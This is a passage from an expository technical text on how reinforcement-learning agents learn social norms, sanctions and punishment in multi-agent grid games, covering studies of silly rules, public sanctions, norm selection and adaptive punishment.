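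The formula assumes that the agent eats at a constant rate, that the game never ends, and that the agent would otherwise have stayed healthy. The end of the episode makes little difference for most berries. One eaten halfway through still causes a loss of about $108g$, although one eaten in the last 100 steps causes none. The assumption about staying healthy is less safe, since a second pink berry does no further damage. (An earlier manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), counts the time an agent spends poisoned from its first pink berry.) If all 24 colours are equally common, an agent that ignores colour and eats 0.2 berries per step will eat about eight pink ones in an episode. Only the first does any harm, so the agent experiences most pink berries as no worse than other berries.

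Even the first pink berry is hard to identify as the cause. At the same rate of eating, the agent eats about 20 other berries before the poison takes effect. The poison then reduces the reward for some other berry, so if that berry is blue, the agent first lowers its estimate of the value of eating blue berries.

The training method probably made this even harder. The networks learned from sequences of 100 steps, so a pink berry and the first reduced reward were never in the same sequence. The later loss of reward could affect what the network learned about eating the berry only through the estimated value of the state at the end of the sequence. To lower that estimate, the network would have had to remember the pink berry, because the screen looks the same whether or not the agent has eaten one.

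A hit from the beam is much easier to learn from, as in Harvest, and it can follow any of the eight pink berries, not just the first.

### What the agents learned

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos and five in the condition without taboos. Each population had 12 independent learners, eight of which played in any one episode, and training ran for about a billion steps.

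| | No rule | Important rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent poisoned | no decline | declines | declines faster and further |
| Hits on unmarked agents | decline fastest | decline | decline |
| Hits on marked agents | none | rise, then fall | rise higher, then fall |
| Collective return after early training | lowest | higher | highest in mid-training |

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a rule. Their collective return then rose above that of the groups without one, even after subtracting all the losses from punishment. The payoffs make this plausible. At 0.2 berries per step, a poisoned agent loses 0.6 points per step, so a hit that takes 20 points from the group produces a net gain if it prevents 34 steps of poisoning. An agent poisoned from step 220 to the end loses 468 points.

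Agents learned the skills in a fixed order. They first learned to stop hitting unmarked neighbours, which raised the collective return quickly because each such hit loses the group 55 points. They then became better at hitting marked ones. Each of these hits earns 15 points, about as much as 19 steps of foraging at 0.2 berries per step, so even a fairly long chase is worth the time. Agents ate fewer taboo berries only after punishment had become common, and the number of hits then fell because there were fewer offenders to hit.

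The silly rule made a second kind of berry taboo. Early in training, agents with this rule ate more taboo berries and were punished more than agents with only one taboo. Later they ate fewer taboo berries, even counting both kinds.

The advantage in collective return was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and, in each period, compared the two conditions that had taboos. The groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth period ($t(28) = 3.94$, $p = 0.0005$), the fifth ($t(28) = 3.26$, $p = 0.003$) and the sixth ($t(28) = 2.43$, $p = 0.022$). If the periods are equally long, these three span about 300 to 600 million steps. Making ten comparisons raises the probability that at least one difference is due to chance. Correcting for this lowers the threshold for $p$ from 0.05 to 0.005, and only the fourth and fifth periods remain significant.

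### Why a pointless rule helped

An agent needs the same skills to punish a neighbour whichever taboo berry it ate, because it always has to notice the mark, chase the neighbour, aim and fire. But it has to learn to avoid each colour of taboo berry separately. A hit removes the mark, so each taboo berry eaten gives the other agents at most one chance to earn a reward for punishing. A second taboo gives them more chances to practise. Once they punish quickly and reliably, each agent learns more easily which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one.

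Köster and colleagues tested this account by taking agents out of the game at 20 points in training and putting each one alone in a room with either a berry or a marked player. They measured how long the agent took to eat the berry or hit the player, up to 30 steps. The agents didn't learn during these tests. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to hit the marked player and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry than agents trained with one taboo. This reluctance can't be a side effect of having fewer offenders or better-behaved neighbours, since the agent was alone with the berry.

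They also checked whether the populations that punished most in the first fifth of training were poisoned least in the second fifth. The relation was strong under the important rule ($r = -0.79$, $p = 0.0004$). It was weaker under the silly rule and could easily be chance ($r = -0.39$, $p = 0.15$). The single-object tests gave similar results ($r = -0.86$, $p < 0.0001$, and $r = -0.46$, $p = 0.085$). The relation may be weaker under the silly rule only because all the populations with that rule punished a lot and ate little poison, which leaves less variation to correlate. The comparison between conditions is better evidence that the extra taboo helped, because the researchers changed the rules directly. The correlations concern how it helped, and they are open to other explanations.

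A second useful rule would presumably provide the same practice, but according to the 2021 manuscript, making a useful rule requires knowing what causes harm, while people can invent silly rules whenever they like.

The manuscript also describes the limits of the benefit more openly than the published article. Groups with the silly rule avoided poison better throughout, yet they scored higher only in the middle of training, so they must have lost points later for some other reason. They may have lost them by upholding a rule that serves no purpose, or by avoiding poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly in general. Skipping the harmless taboo berry shouldn't matter much. If it is one colour in 24, an agent that skips it and finds nothing else loses about 4 percent of its berries, which lowers its score as much as being poisoned for an extra 6 percent of the time. In practice it would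 usually find another berry.

A payoff matrix would not show the benefit of a rule against a harmless berry. In a matrix game, players can simply choose to punish, so they don't need to practise it, and the rule could only lower their payoffs.

### Paid punishers and ready-made rules

Hitting a marked agent earns 15 points, and without that reward no selfish agent would have a reason to do it. Unlike in Harvest, berries are plentiful, so driving a neighbour away gains the punisher no extra food. The poison also harms only the agent that eats it, so without the reward a punisher would lose 20 points and get nothing back. The experiment therefore leaves open why an agent would punish when doing so lowers its own reward.

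The study also leaves open where the rules come from, because the designer chooses the taboo colours. The environment marks every offender immediately and without error, so agents never have to work out or argue over who broke a rule, though they sometimes hit the wrong neighbour.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied "an exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve. They claim only that agents rewarded for punishing offenders learn to do so faster when there are more rules to enforce.

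This reply is sound for the comparison between one taboo and two, because the payment and the marking work the same way in both conditions. The payment also doesn't inflate the collective return, because the 35 points come from the target. The comparison with the groups that had no rule is harder to interpret, because adding the important rule introduces a taboo, a visible mark and a payment all at once. The improvement is therefore evidence for the three combined, not for the taboo alone.

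Köster and colleagues compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where a public official could declare an act unlawful but no public force carried out the penalty. Citizens had to shun an outlaw and could take his property. The reward for hitting a marked agent could thus represent a material gain or an inner urge to punish offenders. The 20-point loss might represent the disapproval people face when they attack the innocent.

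They also suggest how rewards for punishing might have arisen among humans. A group might punish members who fail to punish, and a slight tendency to copy others could then be enough to start the practice. A victim might reward somebody who helps it retaliate. Or punishers might signal their willingness and act only when enough others do the same. The berry game includes none of these mechanisms. Köster and colleagues conjecture that if the environment also marked agents who let an offender go, others would learn to punish them too. Vinitsky and colleagues have built agents that learn for themselves what their group punishes.

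Another objection is that evolution should favour individuals who ignore the silly rules and save themselves the trouble. The reply is that agents learn to punish whatever the group marks as a violation, and their experience of punishing is the same whether the rule is useful or useless. If selection acts on this general willingness to punish, an evolutionary account has to explain how groups first came to have rules, but adding a silly rule to a working system requires no new trait.

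### Silly rules as information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier given a different reason why silly rules might be useful. They begin with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips that ethnographers followed, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They make their arrows to a customary length, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, though much of this doesn't help them hunt. One man who made longer arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialise with the rest of the village.

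In their model, members of a group know all the rules but don't know how many of the other members are willing to punish. Each encounter involves a randomly chosen rule and two randomly chosen members, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing, but still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount of reward by signalling that they are punishers. Any member can leave for good and receive 0 from then on, so if signalling didn't reduce reward, staying would be worthwhile only when more than half of the others are punishers.

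Silly encounters let members learn about each other without risking a loss. If nine encounters in ten are silly, a member sees ten bystanders for each important encounter instead of one. The model adds the silly encounters to the important ones and does not replace any. To keep the important ones equally valuable when they are further apart, it changes the discount factor from $\gamma$ to

$$\gamma_d = 1 - (1-d)(1-\gamma),$$

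where $d$ is the share of encounters that are silly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.9$, the new factor is 0.999.

Members estimate the share of punishers as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, adding 1 to $\alpha$ for each punisher they see and 1 to $\beta$ for each non-punisher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members in three situations.

- **A stable group.** In truth 60 percent are punishers, and members start with $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 20$, a confident estimate of 60 percent. One non-punisher lowers it only to 59 percent. Members have little to learn, so silly rules only add costs, and groups with many of them shrank and collapsed more often as signalling became more expensive.
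- **A false alarm.** The true share is still 60 percent, but members start with $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$. Their estimate is the same, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 40 percent. When signalling was cheap, about 75 percent of the groups with nine silly encounters in ten survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised, if they survived.
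- **A real decline.** Members are equally unsure, but only 40 percent are punishers, so they would do better to leave. Groups with many silly rules broke up much sooner, which here is the better outcome.

The benefit depends on signals that barely reduce the punisher's reward. If signaling reduces it by 0.02 points per encounter, a punisher loses 0.2 points over ten encounters, only one of which is important. When 60 percent of members are punishers, that important encounter is worth only 0.1 points on average, because a member is the victim half the time and then expects to gain 0.2. If each signal instead reduces reward by 0.0005 points, the punisher loses only 0.005 points over the ten encounters, which is less than the 0.1 points gained.

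In this model, members already know how to punish and obey, and silly rules help them find out whether the others will enforce the rules. In the berry game, agents start out unable to do either, and the silly rule helps them learn both. The two explanations are compatible, and a new member of a real group may well need both kinds of help.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, define an important rule as one where an agent's obedience directly benefits another agent. An agent that leaves the poisonous berry alone benefits only itself, so by that definition both taboos in the berry game are silly. The berry game therefore supports the claim that a pointless rule can help a group learn to enforce a useful one. It doesn't test whether the same happens when the useful rule requires agents to give something up for others, as restraint in Harvest does. Under such a rule, agents would have no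 private reason to obey once the punishment stopped.

*Reading the Room* (2026) uses silly rules to test whether large language models can learn a community's norms by watching its members interact. It uses 48 invented norms, such as a requirement to write more than 400 words, and does not tell the models what they are. Since the norms are arbitrary and unlikely to appear in the training data, a model that follows them has probably learned them from the community.

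## Public sanctions: learning what the group punishes

In the game with forbidden berries, the designer chose the taboos and the environment marked every offender. Vinitsky and colleagues give their agents no rules. The agents can hurt each other with a beam, and each must learn from the pattern of hits which behaviour its group punishes. Each agent then earns a small pseudoreward for punishing that behaviour.

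### A record that every agent can read

A *Markov game with public sanctions* is an ordinary Markov game plus a public record of sanctioning opportunities, which are moments when one agent could punish another. In these experiments, agent $i$ has an opportunity to sanction agent $j$ whenever $j$ is within range of $i$'s beam. If $i$ hits $j$, that is a disapproval event. Anything else $i$ does is an approval event, so approval means only that $i$ did not punish $j$.

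Each entry in the record has the form $(i, j, c, z)$. The context $c$ is what agent $i$ had seen when it chose, and $z$ is 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval. If agent 3 comes within range of agent 7 and fires, every agent receives the entry $(3, 7, c, 1)$, where $c$ is agent 3's view of the grid just before the shot.

In general the context could include everything agent $i$ has seen and done so far. Vinitsky and colleagues use a single image, because their agents change colour according to what they have recently done. They compare this to an adult who sees chocolate on a child's face and can tell it stole a cookie without having seen the theft.

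Unlike the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, these agents don't need to see each other's rewards, only who punished whom. This is an advantage if the agents belong to different companies, which may not want to publish their reward functions. It also helps if some participants are people, since a human driver can honk at nearby self-driving cars but can't broadcast a reward signal to them.

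### An agent that learns to disapprove

Each agent has two neural networks. One is its policy, and the other is a classifier $\Psi$, which takes a context and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the group is to punish in it. The classifier trains on the public record. Disapproval is much rarer than approval, so each training batch contains up to 32 disapproval events and 1,024 approval events, and the loss averages the two kinds separately:

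$$-\frac{1}{32}\sum_{\text{disapproved}} \log \Psi(c) \;-\; \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{\text{approved}} \log\bigl(1-\Psi(c)\bigr)$$

Both kinds of event therefore have equal weight, however rare punishment is. A classifier that minimises this loss returns more than 0.5 for exactly those contexts where agents punish more often than average.

Suppose half the agents in range of a beam are grey and half are red, and that agents fire at 3 percent of the grey ones and 1 percent of the red ones. Grey agents then make up 75 percent of the disapproval events and 49.5 percent of the approval events. The classifier's output for a grey agent is $0.75/(0.75+0.495)$, or about 0.6, and for a red agent about 0.33. It treats grey as an offence even though 97 percent of encounters with grey agents pass without a shot. (The main text of Vinitsky and colleagues gives a simpler loss that averages over all events together.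 Under that version the output for grey would be 0.03, and the classifier would approve of almost everything.)

The classifier's output determines the agent's pseudoreward:

- $+\alpha$ if the agent hits another in a context where $\Psi \geq 0.5$
- $-\beta$ if it hits another in a context where $\Psi < 0.5$
- 0 if it doesn't hit anyone

In the main experiments $\beta$ is twice $\alpha$, so an agent that hit everybody in range would gain pseudoreward only if the group disapproved of more than two thirds of its targets. Agents don't need to guess which targets the group disapproves of, though, because each agent's policy network receives the classifier's output as an input.

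This pseudoreward magnifies small differences, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Once the classifier labels grey agents as disapproved of, every agent has a reason to hit them and to spare red ones, so the gap between 3 percent and 1 percent widens. The initial difference may come from random exploration or from agents fighting over food, because the classifier doesn't distinguish those hits from deliberate punishment.

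The pseudoreward does not encourage obedience, so an agent learns to avoid what the group punishes only because hits lower its reward. An agent also loses nothing by letting an offender go, so second-order free-riders, who leave punishment to others, are not punished. Punishing them is unnecessary because the $+\alpha$ gives each agent its own motive to punish offenders.

The last step is to stop training the classifier after a fixed time. If punishment suppresses a behaviour, the record stops including examples of it, and the classifier may stop predicting that the group disapproves of it. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore freeze the classifier after 50 million steps in their version of Cleanup. For their other game, the main text also gives 50 million, while the table of settings gives 100 million. The policies keep learning after the freeze, so agents can still change their behaviour in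 response to a fixed classification of what counts as an offence.

### Two games with several ways to cooperate

In both games, agents have to do some work that brings them no direct reward and agree on which work to do.

*Allelopathic Harvest* has 16 agents and 384 sites where berries grow. Each site is red, green or blue, and agents can replant it in another colour. At each step, an empty site grows a berry with probability $0.0000025 \times c$, where $c$ is the number of sites of its colour. The field produces about 0.37 berries per step if all the sites have the same colour, but only 0.12 if the three colours are equally common. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. All the agents gain from a field of a single colour, but the two halves prefer different colours, and each agent would rather eat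 than plant.

*Clean Up with Startup Problem* has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well if agents clean up mostly one kind, and not at all if they clean both equally, so agents that clean at cross purposes waste their work. (The growth rule in the appendix doesn't fit this description. As printed, it gives almost exactly the same rate for every mixture, probably because of a misplaced factor.)

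An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned up, and can turn grey when it eats. Grey agents are therefore mostly free riders. In an earlier version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid looking like free riders, so the designers made agents less likely to turn grey when most of the field already has one colour.

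The beam has both a delayed and a direct effect on the target's reward. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. The mark fades after 50 steps without a hit. If the target is hit again while marked, it loses 10 points and is out of play for 25 steps. The freeze is the delayed effect, and by the conversion used for Gathering, an agent frozen in a single-coloured field loses only about half a berry. The 10-point penalty is the direct effect and is far larger. The first hit therefore serves mainly as a warning, although it also holds the target still for the next shooter.

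Firing takes up a step in which the agent could have moved, but has no other disadvantage. As in Gathering, agents also have selfish reasons to fire.

### What the groups learned

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Cleanup 10 times. They compared their agents with ordinary A3C learners that had the same beam but no pseudoreward.

In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to cover more than half the berry sites on average, and collective return was higher than for the ordinary learners. In the Cleanup game, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution and also earned more than the ordinary learners. Collective return includes the losses from hits, so the extra food more than made up for them.

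Agents with the classifier hit each other about as often as ordinary learners did in Allelopathic Harvest, and more often in the Cleanup game, so the improvement must come from whom they hit rather than from less fighting. Vinitsky and colleagues checked this by estimating how likely an agent of each colour was to get hit. In groups with the classifier, agents were more likely to be hit if they turned grey or planted the second most common colour than if they planted the dominant one. A learner in such a group can discover that switching to the dominant colour brings fewer hits.

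Most of this learning happened in the first 100 million steps. After that, one group fell back into complete free-riding and a few others shifted slightly.

To find out which parts of the agent mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time and ran the Cleanup game ten times for each change.

| Change | Effect on collective return |
|---|---|
| The classifier never freezes | Rises sharply early on, then falls quickly |
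| Each agent learns only from sanctions that it observes itself | Better than ordinary learners, worse than with the public record |
| $\alpha = \beta = 0.9$ instead of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ | Slightly lower, still better than ordinary learners |

Vinitsky and colleagues offer two explanations for the collapse without freezing. The classifier may forget an offence that no longer occurs. Alternatively, once free riders are rare, most of the remaining hits may land on cooperators through random exploration, which would train the classifier to label cooperation as punishable. The balanced loss makes the second explanation quite plausible. It trains the classifier to label whatever agents punish more than average as an offence, so once the old offenders have gone, the classifier will start to label the behaviour of well-behaved agents this way. The experiment doesn't show which explanation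 is correct.

The result for private sanctions suggests that the public record helps but isn't essential. An agent that learns only from the events around it has fewer examples for each update, so its estimate of the norm is probably noisier.

The change to 0.9 removes the two-to-one ratio and lowers the penalty for an unpopular hit below the value of an apple, so an agent can profit by defying the group if the shot wins it an apple. Either effect could have caused the slight drop in return.

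The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible sign in that image. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier for short video clips could learn other norms. The agent also fails in the Coin Game, as the next section describes.

### How a group gets stuck with blue berries

Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved, and the pseudoreward then strengthens the habit.

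The growth rule gives an idea of how much these groups lose. The table shows what an agent would earn over 1,000 steps if the agents ate every berry soon after it grew and shared the berries equally. These figures ignore the time spent planting and any losses from hits.

| Colour of the field | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| All red | 46 | 23 |
| All green | 23 | 46 |
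| All blue | 23 | 23 |
| A third of each | 10 | 10 |

A blue field gives every agent more than twice the reward of a mixed one, so a group that settles on blue has solved most of its problem. Switching from blue to red would still double the reward of half the agents and leave the other half no worse off.

Yet no single agent has a reason to start the change. If a share $x$ of a blue field turns red, the reward of an agent that prefers red is proportional to $2x^2 + (1-x)^2$. This is 1 when the field is all blue, falls to two thirds when a third is red, and returns to 1 only when two thirds is red. Agents would have to replant 256 sites before even the agents that prefer red were better off. The agents that prefer green would lose reward throughout the transition and gain nothing at the end.

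Sanctions add to this barrier, because an agent that plants a red berry turns red, and the others can see that it has broken the norm. But the growth rule alone would discourage a lone agent from switching to red, so a blue field is not by itself evidence that sanctions keep the group planting blue. The estimates of which agents get hit are better evidence, since they show that groups punish agents for planting another colour.

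Norms can thus change the payoffs so that cooperating becomes an equilibrium, as the fines did in the first section's Schelling diagram, or select one of several existing equilibria. In Allelopathic Harvest they do both, because punishment makes free-riding less attractive and its early pattern influences which colour the group plants. The pseudoreward rewards agreement with the group rather than a high collective return, so nothing in the method favours the better colours.

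### Punishment can hold almost anything in place

The biologists Boyd and Richerson (1992) had already argued, in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in human groups, whether or not the behaviour is useful.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each member of a group of $n$ loses $c$ points by following some custom, and that the others each take $p$ points from anyone who doesn't follow it. Obeying is better for the individual whenever

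$$(n-1)\,p > c.$$

This condition doesn't depend on whether the custom benefits the group. In a group of 16 where each of the other 15 members takes 1 point from an offender, punishment can enforce any custom that costs less than 15 points to follow, even a harmful one.

Learning from public sanctions assumes that other agents do punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that when punishers lose more than they gain, agents are tempted to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. If punishers gain more than they lose, punishing can spread at first, but according to the 1992 analysis it never becomes more than modestly common.

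Boyd and Richerson's solution is to make failing to punish an offence too. Suppose a member loses $k$ points by punishing one offender. A member who refuses keeps those $k$ points but loses $(n-1)p$ when the others punish it, so refusing leaves it worse off if $(n-1)p > k$. Once nearly everyone obeys, members also rarely have to punish, so they lose almost nothing by being willing to.

People don't seem to need such pressure. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) starts from evidence that people punish non-cooperators even in one-shot interactions, where they can't benefit from the offender's better behaviour later, and treats this as an evolutionary puzzle. The classifier agents, by contrast, punish because their designers reward them with $\alpha$ for doing so.

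Boyd and Richerson show which customs can survive once they are common, but little about which custom a group will adopt. The experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues add a mechanism for adoption, in which chance differences in early punishment grow into a norm.

### Norms without punishment

A group can also get stuck with an inferior norm when nobody punishes at all. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) studies norms that tell players how to respond to a signal, such as a traffic light. These norms are based on the correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a signal that suggests an action, and no player gains by disobeying its own signal as long as the others obey theirs. The signals of different players may be related. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

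The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers meet at a crossroads. With the payoffs from the first section, each driver gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose that a third of the time, a light signals both drivers to stop. The rest of the time, it signals one driver to go and the other to stop, with each driver equally likely to be the one who goes.

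A driver who sees "go" knows that the other driver must stop, so going earns 4 and stopping only 3. A driver who sees "stop" knows that the other driver is equally likely to stop or go. Stopping then earns $(3+1)/2 = 2$ on average, and going earns $(4+0)/2 = 2$, so disobeying gains nothing. Drivers who follow the light average $(3+4+1)/3 \approx 2.67$ points. Without a light, in the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each stops half the time and earns only 2 on average.

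The light can't tell both drivers to stop much more often than this, because a driver who saw "stop" would then expect the other to stop too, and would go. If the light never tells both to go, Puelma Touzel's condition for obedience is

$$b \leq \frac{1}{1+2L},$$

where $b$ is how often both drivers see "stop" and $L = T - R$ is what a driver gains by going when the other stops. For $L = 1$ the limit is one third. The greater the temptation, the less often the light can tell both drivers to stop.

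Drivers could also do the opposite of what the light suggests. If $b$ is one fifth, drivers who obey the light average 2.6 points. Drivers who reverse it crash whenever both see "stop", and average 2. But once everyone reverses the light, a single driver who obeys it does worse, so the bad norm is stable too.

Puelma Touzel simulated populations using replicator dynamics, a model in which norms with above-average payoffs spread. When $b$ was high, populations ended up following the light from nearly every starting mixture, but when it was lower, a substantial share of starting mixtures led to the reversed norm. As in Allelopathic Harvest, the norm a group ends up with depends on its history, although here drivers never fine each other.

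The model is much simpler than a grid world. Drivers meet in random pairs, their rewards don't depend on the state of the world, and their actions don't change it. An appendix replaces the light with a sample of what other players did in the previous round. This makes the players somewhat more like the classifier agents, since the group's behaviour guides them much as the record of sanctions guides those agents.

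### Paying for the jobs that nobody wants

If punishment can enforce almost any norm, something else has to select the good ones. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) uses a search that keeps the norms under which a group earns the most reward.

In the model, individuals occupy the cells of a grid and interact with their eight nearest neighbours. At each step, every individual picks a role and learns by trial and error which role earns the most reward. In *settlement maintenance*, the roles are forager, hunter, cleaner and soldier. Hunting earns more than foraging but works only if enough neighbours hunt too. Cleaners keep waste from building up and soldiers protect their neighbours from attacks, but neither role earns any reward.

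A norm in this model is a table that gives, for each pair of roles, how much an individual in one role rewards or punishes a neighbour in the other. Everyone in the group applies the same table. The search starts with a random table, changes it slightly, lets the group learn its roles again, and keeps the new table if the score is higher. The score is the average payoff minus a penalty for each rule in the table, which favours simple norms.

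Punishers in this model receive everything their targets lose. An individual that punishes a neighbour by 1 point takes that point for itself, and one that rewards a neighbour pays from its own earnings. No points disappear, whereas a hit in Harvest destroys 51. Both kinds of sanction are therefore transfers, and the only difference is who the rule names as the one acting. In the version without waste or attacks, the search found two single-rule norms, one in which hunters punish foragers and one in which foragers reward hunters. Both move points from foragers to hunters. (Individuals should be able to pay only what they have. The printed algorithm has this condition the wrong way round.)

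In a version with waste, one evolved norm had hunters take 1.45 points from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. The first rule probably helps hunting get started, since an early hunter without enough partners can still collect from foragers. The second rewards cleaning. If each hunter earns the full 6 points, a cleaner among eight hunters receives 4.8 points per step, not far below the 5.4 that a hunter keeps after giving 0.60 to one cleaner.

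Yaman and colleagues ran the search 30 times in each of five versions of the game. Groups with evolved norms came closest to the best arrangement found by a direct search over role assignments. Selfish learners without sanctions all became foragers and did worst. Individuals that learned from their neighbours' average payoff, alone or combined with their own, did better than selfish learners but worse than those with sanctions.

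Individuals must punish whenever the table requires it, even though punishing lowers their own payoff, so second-order free-riding cannot arise. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a further norm that requires people to sanction as their group does. They also point out that a suitable table could steer a group towards any behaviour, as in Boyd and Richerson's argument. The norms are useful because the search scores them by the whole group's payoff. In human history, competition between groups would play that role, but the model doesn't include it.

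The search was less reliable in a second game, *common pasture*, where herders graze greedily or considerately and workers can make the grass grow faster. When the score penalised extra rules, only 4 of 30 searches in one of the game's five versions, and 7 of 30 in another, found a norm that kept the pasture alive. Some groups had many workers even when their work had no effect on the grass. A worker's cell holds no herder, so these workers helped by not grazing.

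## How large a fine must be, and who pays to impose it

A fine can enforce a norm only if it is large enough to deter offenders and somebody is willing to impose it. In Yaman and colleagues' model, a shared table settles both matters. Tang and colleagues' Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, which did better than LOLA in the Coin Game, lets each agent work out for itself which actions harm it, without a shared table. A fixed rule then determines whom the agent fines, how often and how heavily.

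### What adaptive punishment does

Each agent judges the others with a network called the defection predictor. When agent $i$ judges agent $j$, the predictor takes in what $i$ sees and what the remaining agents are doing, and returns a probability $\sigma(a)$ for each action $a$ that $j$ could take. Tang and colleagues train it to choose $j$'s action so that $i$ earns as little as possible. They also add a bonus, with weight $\beta$, for the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how even they are. If $r_i(a)$ is $i$'s reward when $j$ takes action $a$, the solution is

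$$\sigma(a) \propto e^{-r_i(a)/\beta},$$

so more harmful actions get higher probabilities. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.

Suppose $j$ stands next to $i$'s coin in the Coin Game, and one of $j$'s four moves takes the coin. That move lowers $i$'s reward by 2 points, and the other three don't affect it. With $\beta = 1$, taking the coin gets a probability of 71 percent and each other move about 10 percent. The cut-off is 25 percent, so only taking the coin counts as a defection.

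The objective, as printed, includes only $i$'s reward on the same step, so it covers only direct effects. In Harvest, it would not identify the agent that eats the last apple in a corner.

The most harmful action carries the full fine $\delta$, and a lesser defection carries the fraction $\sigma(a)/\sigma_{\max}$ of it. The punisher loses the same fraction of $c$, the amount it loses when it imposes the full fine. In a test where players could also make small contributions to a common pool, the fine was $\delta$ for contributing nothing, 79 and 70 percent of $\delta$ for the two small contributions, and zero for a full contribution.

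Agents fine only some defections. Tang and colleagues divide time into windows of fixed length, and each agent tracks how often another defects in each window. A window counts as a failure if defections didn't fall from the previous window, or stayed close to their earlier average, unless they were already rare. The first two windows count as successes by default. The probability of fining the next defection is 1 minus the share of past windows that were failures. Against a partner that always defects, this probability falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on.

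### The threshold in a public goods game

In the public goods game that Tang and colleagues use, five players each receive 1 point per round and decide whether to contribute it to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 3 and divides it equally. A contributor gives up 1 point and gets back $3/5 = 0.6$, so a player gains 0.4 by defecting, whatever the others do.

If each of the other four players fines a defector $\delta$, the defector loses $4\delta$. Contributing is better when

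$$4\delta > 0.4, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta > 0.1.$$

With $n$ players, an endowment $e$ and a multiplier $r$, the condition is $(n-1)\,\delta > e(1 - r/n)$.

The reward an agent loses by punishing doesn't appear in this condition because it is the same whether or not the agent contributes. All agents punish, including those that defect. This also means that everyone defecting is not an equilibrium, unlike in the first section's Schelling diagram.

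Tang and colleagues then ran simulations with fines and costs from 0 to 1.4, in steps of 0.1. With a fine of 0.3 or more, the agents learned full cooperation at every cost. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only if the cost was at most 0.4. Tang and colleagues describe these results as highly consistent with their derivation. That is true for the larger fines, but at 0.2 the result depends on the cost, which has no effect in the derivation. The researchers suggest that a small fine deters too little and that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn.

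A more specific explanation, which nobody has tested, is the falling probability of punishment. If agents fine each defection with probability $q$, the condition becomes $q\delta > 0.1$, so a fine of 0.2 deters only if $q$ is above 1/2, and a fine of 0.3 only if $q$ is above 1/3. A high cost makes an agent's reward swing with the number of other agents that defect, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what its own contribution is worth. Agents that learn slowly keep defecting, and the others respond by punishing less.

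The same rule could reward an agent for continuing to defect. With a fine of 0.7, four punishers deter defection only while $q$ is above 1/7. An agent that defected steadily for eight windows would bring $q$ down to that level and would gain by defecting from then on. Ordinary learners don't plan this far ahead, but an agent that anticipates how others respond might.

### Results in four grid games

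Tang and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds. In each, they set the fine to offset what an agent could gain by defecting, and the punishing agent lost as much reward as the agent it fined. The designer therefore has to know the gain from defecting in advance.

| Game | Agents | Defection | Fine and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Taking the other's coin | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Leaving others to clear snow, which gives everyone 6 points but costs the clearer 4 | 2.1 |
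| Stag Hunt | 4 | Hunting a hare for 1 point instead of joining a stag hunt for 10 shared points | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | Taking a forbidden berry for 4 points, which permanently cuts the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1 | 0.7 |

Adaptive punishment reached the highest or nearly the highest return in all four. D3C, a method in which agents learn to mix their rewards with those of others, also did well in the first three, but in Foraging it did worse than ordinary independent learners.

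The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time. In one test they replaced the trained predictor with a random network, and in another they fixed the probability of punishment at 1.

| Environment return | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 18.96 | 439.3 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| Probability fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 18.96 | 438.8 |

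The trained predictor accounts for almost all of the benefit. In the Coin Game, two greedy players would earn a score near zero. In the Stag Hunt, a score near zero is worse than selfish play, since a single hare is worth 1 point. Poorly targeted fines seem to have stopped the agents from hunting at all.

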